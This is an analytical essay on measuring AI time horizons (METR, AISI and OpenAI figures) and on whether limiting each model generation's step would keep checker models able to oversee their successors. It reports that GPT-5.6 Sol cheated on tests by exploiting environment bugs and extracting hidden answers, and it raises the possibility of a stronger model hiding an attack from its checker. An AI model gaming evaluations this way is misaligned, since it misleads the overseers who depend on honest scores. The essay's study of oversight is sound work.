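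Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic would meet it if capabilities advanced twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI was plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

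A company can cross a speed threshold while staying within a limit on the step. If it doubles its speed and halves the time between generations, the step stays the same, but the checkers have half as long to check each model.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

The step formula treats the change from 3 minutes to 6 as equal to the change from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their re-analysis of METR's results for 26 AI models on TH1.1. Their flexible curve is a spline, which can be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as longer tasks never get easier on average. All the AI models share the same curve:

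log-odds of success = α − β f(log2 t)

Here t is the task's baseline time, α is the model's ability, β sets how strongly difficulty affects success, and f converts task length into difficulty. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's curve with the same slope for every model.

Their second version uses item-response theory, which statisticians developed for educational tests to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of the value that f predicts from the task's length, an effect shared by similar tasks, and a remainder, so two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ in how hard they are for an AI. It also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated runs on a task to agree. A model's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve with a shared slope, which treats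 runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

In both versions, difficulty rises almost in a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

The formula shows why. A model's 50% horizon H is the length at which its log-odds are zero, so f(log2 H) = α/β. The difference in ability between two models, in units of difficulty, is:

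α_new/β − α_old/β = f(log2 H_new) − f(log2 H_old)

This difference is proportional to the number of doublings where f is straight. Where f is nearly flat, a model's horizon can double several times with little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had unusually similar chances of success at every task length they compared, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Under the formula, the two are almost two doublings apart.

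They do not establish why the curve is flat there. One possible reason is the overhead METR saw in its recordings of people doing short tasks. Long instructions make a task take longer for a person, but they don't necessarily make it harder for an AI, which can read them almost at once.

On tasks held out from the fit, both versions predicted success better than METR's curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curves comes from the pooled results. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the re-analysis gives little reason to revise the steps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which lie between one hour and about five hours. But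 it makes comparing those steps with the ones around GPT-4 less reliable.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimates of ability and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. METR's straight line seems to average over the flat stretch, so its published horizons behave like a measure of general ability on the suite, expressed in minutes. If so, the formula still partly holds, because a doubling of the published horizon is a fairly constant gain in ability, though it describes the length of the tasks less accurately.

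If a weaker model does the checking, the developer probably cares most about the gap in ability between it and the model it checks, and the published horizons may measure that gap quite well. If people do the checking, the developer wants to know how long the tasks are, because task length is supposed to predict the reviewers' hours. The published figures are least reliable for that purpose for models with horizons of a few minutes.

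Equal gains in ability may not make checking harder by equal amounts. In these models, equal gains multiply the odds of success by the same factor, which is a choice of scale. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that benchmark scores may show only which model is better, not by how much, so a small rise in score could reflect a very large gain in capability, or the reverse. His objection also applies to horizons if they are meant to measure capability in general. Someone would have to measure the difficulty of checking to find out whether two doublings increase it twice as much as one does.

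### A limit of one doubling per generation

Suppose a developer required each generation to be no more than one doubling ahead of the model that checks it. If the developer used horizons from the flexible curve, this rule would have been too strict between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range spans 3.9 doublings and would have required at least four checked steps to cover a small gain in ability. The rule would be too lax in a range where difficulty rose unusually fast with task length, since a single doubling could correspond to a large gain.

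The flat stretch is now mostly of historical interest, because frontier models passed it before 2026. The risk now lies with longer tasks, since TH1.1 has none over about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and they warn that checks based on a linear model would not detect a new flat or steep stretch. Clymer's ladder starts at three months of work, or about 500 working hours, which is four doublings longer than the longest task in the suite.

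The rule would also have to specify a success rate. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings ahead of GPT-5 at 50% success, just over the limit, but only 0.1 ahead at 80%. Fitting one slope for all models removes this conflict, because the step is then the same at every success rate.

A more workable rule would limit the gap in ability between the new model and the model that checks it, with both measured on the same tasks. The developer could still express the limit as one doubling if it specified which doubling, for example the gain in ability that takes a model from a two-hour horizon to a four-hour one. Before applying the rule to longer tasks, the developer would need enough of them to see whether difficulty still rises with length at the same rate.

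## How uncertain the estimates are

A limit of one doubling per generation is useful only if a developer can measure the increase in time horizon to within much less than a doubling. Published estimates are not that precise. METR gives each estimate a 95% confidence interval, and the interval Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings.

METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap. It builds a new suite by sampling at random from the original, first task families, then tasks, then runs, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve to the new suite, records the horizon and repeats the process. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The first four rows below come from METR's January 2026 table for TH1.1.

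| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 |

The interval shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. In a March 2026 review of its method, METR judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of error, often a factor of two in each direction. But the bootstrap treats the baseline times, the shape of the curve and the scoring of each run as correct, and any of them can be wrong.

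### The shortage of long tasks

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure appears to predate a correction that lowered the estimate to 12. The range from 8 to 20 hours spans 1.3 doublings, so the uncertainty from one task can be larger than the entire step that a one-doubling limit would allow.

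About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench research problems, where it had done much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Seeing the solutions in training could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects instead that the model is very good at optimization problems, and that a few of them strongly affect the estimate at the long end of the suite.

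An estimate from a different suite shows how much a horizon can depend on assumptions about missing long tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* fitted a curve to the available tasks and estimated a horizon of 150 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it does not write out its reasoning. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail all of them, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. That is a change of three doublings with no new information about the model. The assumption of total failure may be too harsh, but testing it would require real tasks of that length.

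Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31 in TH1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs for it.

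### Errors in the baseline times

Only five of the 31 long tasks have measured times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead.

METR assessed how noisy measured and estimated task times are by comparing repeated attempts at the same task, and by comparing estimates with times it measured later. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take 4 hours or 64.

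These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on the longest tasks in the suite. A task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated its length, so most of those tasks are probably shorter than their listed times. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the baseline times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The results suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25 to 40% lower, while the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for frontier models.

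Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to how METR chose its human participants as well as to how few there were. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, METR used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and some people contributed several. METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that the group is too small and unrepresentative to support conclusions about software engineers as a whole. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, although he acknowledges that there were also bonuses for speed.

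METR has conceded part of this in response to similar criticism. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the tasks, distrusted the baseline times because they leave out attempts that people abandoned or that METR cut off at eight hours. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the METR paper, replied that his team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. METR had already spent more than $150,000. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, though he still believed in the core results.

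METR says that its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for someone who already knows the project. It thinks its baseline times are probably too long for experts in their usual jobs. This only partly answers Witkin's objection. It limits the claim to people with little context, but it doesn't show that METR timed a representative sample of them.

How much Witkin's criticism matters depends on how the horizon is used. If everyone METR timed worked at half the normal speed, every baseline time would be twice as long as it should be, and so would every horizon. A manager who used the horizon to plan reviewers' hours would be off by a factor of two. But the doubling time and the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same.

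ErnestScribbler tested this in a November 2026 re-analysis that allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If all the baseline times are off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Including uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because that calculation covers random errors but not a bias shared by the whole group. The re-analysis is one person's blog post, with code written almost entirely by AI. However, its main result follows from arithmetic, because a constant factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

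METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would understate how fast time horizons are growing. Suppose the people who took eight hours on a long task were twice as fast as those who took one hour on a short task. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the long task, so a model that METR recorded as moving from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one would have gained four doublings on a consistent scale, not three. If the times for long tasks were overestimated, the effect would be the opposite. Nobody has shown which error is larger. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people got the harder tasks and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

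### Changes of suite and of curve

A new task suite can change the same model's horizon by as much as a typical step. For example, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, or 0.6 doublings, from TH1 to TH1.1. The new estimate of 214 minutes was still within METR's original error bars of 68 to 281 minutes.

Fitting the curve differently has a smaller effect. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made every curve a little too shallow. METR found that this inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, by at most about a third of a doubling, because their success rates seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks. It generally lowered the horizons of weak models, which exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models.

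Even after the correction, the standard curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow partly because of a few failures on easy tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, the model's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 doublings.

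### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

All these errors arise even if METR scores every run correctly. METR (2026) could not settle on a way to score the runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

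METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to over 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, a range of nearly ten doublings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to that model's 12-hour horizon, the same runs imply no progress, 2.6 doublings, or more than 4.5 doublings, depending on how METR treats the cheating runs.

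Each way of counting a run in which the model cheated has a fault. Counting it as a failure can make the estimated horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When METR left such runs out, it had no data for several long tasks that would have been most informative about the upper limit.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

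To decide whether a run counts as a success, someone has to judge whether the model did the work as intended, because a model can get a passing score by cheating. METR's reviewers make that judgment for the runs that its searches flag, but a cheat that nobody flags counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. People therefore have to check a good deal of a new model's work before a developer can use the horizon to work out how much checking the model needs. If newer models cheat more subtly, the estimate will also become less reliable when the developer needs it most.

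### How the errors affect a step

Since a step compares two horizons, errors that affect both models equally cancel. In terms of variance, a measure of how widely an estimate scatters, the relation is:

Var(s) = Var(log2 H_new) + Var(log2 H_old) − 2 Cov(log2 H_new, log2 H_old)

The last term is the covariance, which is large if the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. It should be substantial when two models attempt the same tasks, because if METR happened to choose unusually easy long tasks, both estimates would be too high.

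The uncertainty in the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 depends heavily on how correlated the errors in their two horizons are. The estimated step is 0.6 doublings. If the errors were independent, the published intervals would imply a range of about −0.9 to 2.0 doublings, so the newer model could have the shorter horizon. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the range would be about 0.1 to 1.0. METR bootstraps each model separately, so its published intervals do not show the actual correlation.

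A paired comparison would measure the uncertainty in the step from one model's time horizon to the next model's. The evaluator draws a random set of tasks, fits a curve to each model's results on that set, and calculates the step. Repeating this with many random sets gives an interval for the step. METR has published its TH1.1 data, so outsiders could do this for the models it covers. For an internal model, the developer would have to run the same tasks with the old and new models.

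Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better, though people often check for overlap when they don't have such a comparison. Suppose a new model passes every task that the old one passes, and five more. Harder or easier tasks would have moved both scores in the same direction, but the new model would probably have stayed ahead. Overlap is a poor test even for independent estimates, since one is unlikely to be at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom.

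Comparing intervals alone can miss a difference between two sets of results, as METR's change of evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect shows. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR compared the scores task by task, both o3 and GPT-4o did better with Vivaria by a statistically significant margin.

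Pairing does not remove errors that mainly affect one of the models. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% and changed most others by no more than 10%, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 would shrink from about 1.2 doublings to roughly half a doubling. Noise in the baseline times also affects the strongest models most, and two models that cheat at different rates will have different scoring errors. All three problems are worst for the newest model, the one a developer would be trying to check.

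### Planning around a trend or limiting a step

The estimates are most reliable for showing a trend over many models. From the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If the last estimate were wrong by a full doubling, the number of doublings would change by about 15%. The same error would be larger than the whole increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

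METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. A developer that finishes a new generation every four months can therefore expect an average increase of 0.8 to 1.1 doublings per generation. This is precise enough for rough planning, such as deciding how many reviewers to hire over the next year. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because changing the task suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, a larger shift than any in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis.

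A limit on each step is meant to catch unusually large jumps by particular models, but the trend can't show these jumps, and two separately published horizons can't show them reliably. Even if GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same estimated horizon, the step between them could be up to 1.5 doublings if their errors are treated as independent. To enforce the limit, a developer would need a paired interval that ended below one doubling. With the illustrative correlation of 0.9 between the models' errors, only models with an estimated step of about half a doubling or less would pass.

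For models with horizons beyond 16 hours, TH1.1 has too few hard tasks to support even that test. Adding long tasks narrowed the intervals in TH1.1, so the longer tasks in TH2 should probably narrow them too. A narrower interval would not necessarily mean a more accurate horizon. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, and METR's bootstrap for TH1.1 did not cover errors in baseline times. A developer relying on TH2 to enforce a limit would need to know how much the step changes if those estimates are wrong by a factor of four.

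## How horizons differ between domains and between benchmarks and real work

A time horizon, however precisely measured, applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's suites consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so one model's horizons in two domains can differ more than two successive models' horizons in the same domain.

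If the horizon in one domain is a constant multiple of the horizon in another, the step from one generation to the next is the same in both, because the constant cancels out. The step differs only if the two horizons grow at different rates.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made the first broad comparison, using existing results from nine benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of logistic curve as for its own suite, correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

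Most public scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which is not enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score. When it tested this method on its own suite, the horizons were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%.

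The last column of the table converts the doubling times into the step for a developer that finishes a new generation every four months.

| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time | Step in four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 0.7 to 2 |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | similar |
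| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months | 0.2 |

METR's own suite was in the middle of the first group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

The self-driving figure is the clearest exception, but it covers only Tesla's system. METR took the average distance the system drove before the driver had to take over, converted it to driving time, and multiplied by ln 2 to get a half-life, assuming a constant hazard as in Ord's model. METR thinks Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow growth may therefore be weak evidence about self-driving in general.

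The baseline times are much rougher than those in METR's own suite. For a set of contest mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such estimates and that any single benchmark's result is noisy, so the broad agreement between domains is more reliable than any one row of the table.

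The slope also varies between benchmarks, which changes how many doublings a given improvement in score represents. In the logistic model, the relation is:

s = (change in log-odds of success) / b

Suppose a new model raises the success rate on some set of tasks from 50% to 65%, an increase in log-odds of 0.62. That increase corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon if the slope is 0.6, but only about half a doubling if the slope is 1.2. METR encountered this problem on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where success falls steeply as problems get longer. Because the shortcut assumes a slope of 0.6, it converted a high score for OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than the full method gave.

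On some benchmarks, task length hardly predicts success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR does not consider meaningful. A question about an hour-long video may depend on only a few moments in it, so a longer video need not involve more steps. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on low-paying and high-paying jobs. METR recommends reporting a plain success rate in such cases. For work of this kind, a developer can't express the difference between two AI generations in doublings of task length.

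All of these figures except Tesla's come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same domain. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR could not tell whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured horizons for hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon as its headline figure, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

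In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. For a developer that releases a new generation every four months, that revision raised the expected increase per generation from 0.5 doublings to 0.85. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

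AISI can't say how large that jump was, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none over 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. On METR's software tasks, the model's 80% horizon was about four hours. The two suites differ in their tasks, time estimates and token limits, so the comparison is inexact, but a developer who knew only the software figure would have underestimated how long a hacking task the model could do reliably.

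The token limit keeps the results comparable, but it may hide part of a new model's improvement over its predecessor. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. If a developer runs its new model with 100 million tokens per task, the model may be further ahead of its predecessor than a test with 2.5 million shows. Without the limit, success rates on the suite were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

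A large improvement can also occur without a new model name. During testing, AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other, which no model had completed before. A developer that tests only models with new names could miss an improvement like this.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

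AI companies can also count how often their own researchers get usable results from AI agents. OpenAI published such figures in two reports in late 2026, both with the main title *Research acceleration*. The first appeared in September and covered January to July.

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, which was estimated rather than measured. It excluded tasks whose outcome the judging agent could not determine, as well as any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

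Success rates generally rose over those months, but a person still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 40% of tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reported success for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
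| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely with the type of work. The table below adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the categories are broader than others.

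| Type of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

With a slope of 0.6, the difference between 79% and 25% equals about four doublings of the time horizon. Some of that difference may come from task length, since checking on a training run probably takes a person less time than writing the software that serves a model to users. But even if length accounted for half of it, the remaining gap between two kinds of work at the same company would be larger than any step between successive record holders in METR's 2025 data.

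### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that these figures contradict the time horizon charts. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, he gets about nine minutes from a similar chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The horizons projected from benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his figure) and six hours for Google (41 times).

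Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the work as a whole.

Naam's benchmark figures are projections based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such conversions have already caused problems for the step formula. But the projection explains only a small part of the gap, since the four-hour horizon of Mythos Preview, an older model, is still 15 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI.

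The two horizons also measure human time differently. METR's baseline times reflect people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows its code well, a task that METR would time at ten hours could count as a one-hour task at OpenAI. In its September report, OpenAI refers only to the time "a human would take", so the size of this effect is uncertain. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33 times to 3.3 times, or from five doublings to 1.7.

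METR also writes clear instructions and removes broken tasks, while a researcher may give an agent an ambiguous request or ask for something that can't be done. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. With a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter for an equally capable agent. Naam has already lengthened OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, so they cannot explain the remaining gap unless his adjustment is too small. He says the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions.

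The definition of success could explain the rest. METR scores the final result, and nobody helps the agent. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. But a researcher watching an agent may step in when it would have recovered on its own, or may change the request. A gap of 3.3 times corresponds to the difference between 92% and 80% success on the same tasks, again with a slope of 0.6. The gap would close if, in 12 of every 100 short tasks, researchers intervened when the agent would otherwise have finished correctly.

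Other errors make agents look better than they are. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people then have to fix. If the classifier counts some of this work as successful, the true in-house horizon is even shorter than Naam's figure. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also make the figure too high if agents do worse on those tasks.

Naam is therefore right that a company can't read a benchmark horizon as hours of its own researchers' work. But he goes too far when he calls the charts wrong about current capabilities, since differences in how people count time and success could explain most or all of the gap. A manager planning reviews should use the in-house rates either way, because a failed request takes a reviewer's time even if it failed because it was unclear, and the manager has to schedule employees' hours.

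### Whether real work is improving more slowly

Naam's second claim, which matters more for the step, is that OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If so, the gap between benchmarks and real work is not a constant factor, and steps measured on benchmarks are larger than those in real work.

OpenAI's published rates for March and October allow a rough check. The logarithmic midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The log-odds of success in October were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one, a slope of 0.46 per doubling. In March they were −1.21 and −1.90, a slope of 0.69. Extending the line through each month's two points gives the horizons below.

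| | March | October | Change in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would double 1.9 times over these seven months. The 50% horizon grew somewhat less than that, and the 80% horizon barely grew, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% figures come from extending a line through two points to tasks less than a tenth as long as those in the data, so a small error in the slope changes them a lot.

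The estimate of slow growth also depends on letting the slope change between the two months. If the slope was 0.6 in both, the improvement was 1.7 doublings in the shorter group and 2.1 in the longer one, which is about what METR's trend predicts. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted results on METR's tasks better than separate ones, though nobody has tested this on OpenAI's data. The flatter curve in October could mean that agents improved most on long tasks and remained unreliable on short ones. It could also come from noisier time estimates, because putting tasks in the wrong length group makes the groups look more alike.

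Changes in what researchers delegate affect all of these estimates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may account for part of the improvement. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work: monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, overall success rises from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

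OpenAI's September report offers some sign of a shift in that direction. It describes especially notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. That growth is measured in tokens rather than tasks, so it doesn't show how the mix changed within each length group. Researchers may also have begun delegating harder tasks of the same length as they came to trust the agents more, which would hide some of the improvement.

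A company could separate these effects by giving each new model the same fixed sample of past requests. It would have to restore the code and data as they were when each request was made, and find a way to judge the results without the original researcher's help. The sample would measure the change from one model to the next on real work, with the mix of requests held constant. Live success rates would still be the measure of how models perform on the work reviewers currently face.

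The oversight burden can rise even if the horizon grows slowly. By October, according to Infobae, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. At their peak, two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Over a slightly longer period, the 50% horizon in the table grew by a factor of 2.6. The amount of agent work that someone might have to check therefore grew much faster than the horizon.

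### Applying a coding step to alignment research

Alignment research combines several kinds of work on which agents have very different success rates. Researchers write code, launch training runs, analyze results, build environments for evaluating models, and decide which questions are worth asking. A new model could have twice its predecessor's time horizon in coding but a much larger gain, or almost none, in some of the other work.

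OpenAI's interviews with its researchers give a reason to expect less progress on ideas than on code. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people, as they had for the previous model. These recollections come from a small number of people and don't measure a horizon, but they suggest that a new model can start to contribute ideas in one area of research while people still supply them in safety work. Models' poor results on METR's new judgment-heavy tasks are another reason to expect less progress on ideas than on code.

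The step could also be larger than in coding, particularly if one weakness has been holding a model back. METR quotes an analysis of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, which found that more than 75% of failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models often had a sensible plan but clicked in the wrong place. A successor that clicked accurately might go from tasks of a minute or two to much longer ones without any improvement in coding. METR had data on very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up like this or stay behind.

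A developer who wanted to limit each step would therefore have to measure the step and apply the limit separately for each kind of work that needs oversight. Suppose a new model is 0.6 doublings ahead of its checker in coding, 0.3 ahead in designing evaluations and 2 ahead in hacking. It would pass a one-doubling limit applied only to coding or to the average of the three, 0.97 doublings, although the checker might be unable to recognize an attack that the new model had hidden in its code.

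Conceptual work is the hardest part of alignment research to include in such a measurement. OpenAI's method works only when the classifier can determine a task's outcome, and researchers often disagree about whether a conceptual argument succeeds. If a developer leaves out the disputed cases, the step will describe only the part of alignment research that is easiest to check.

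## How checking cost could grow with task length

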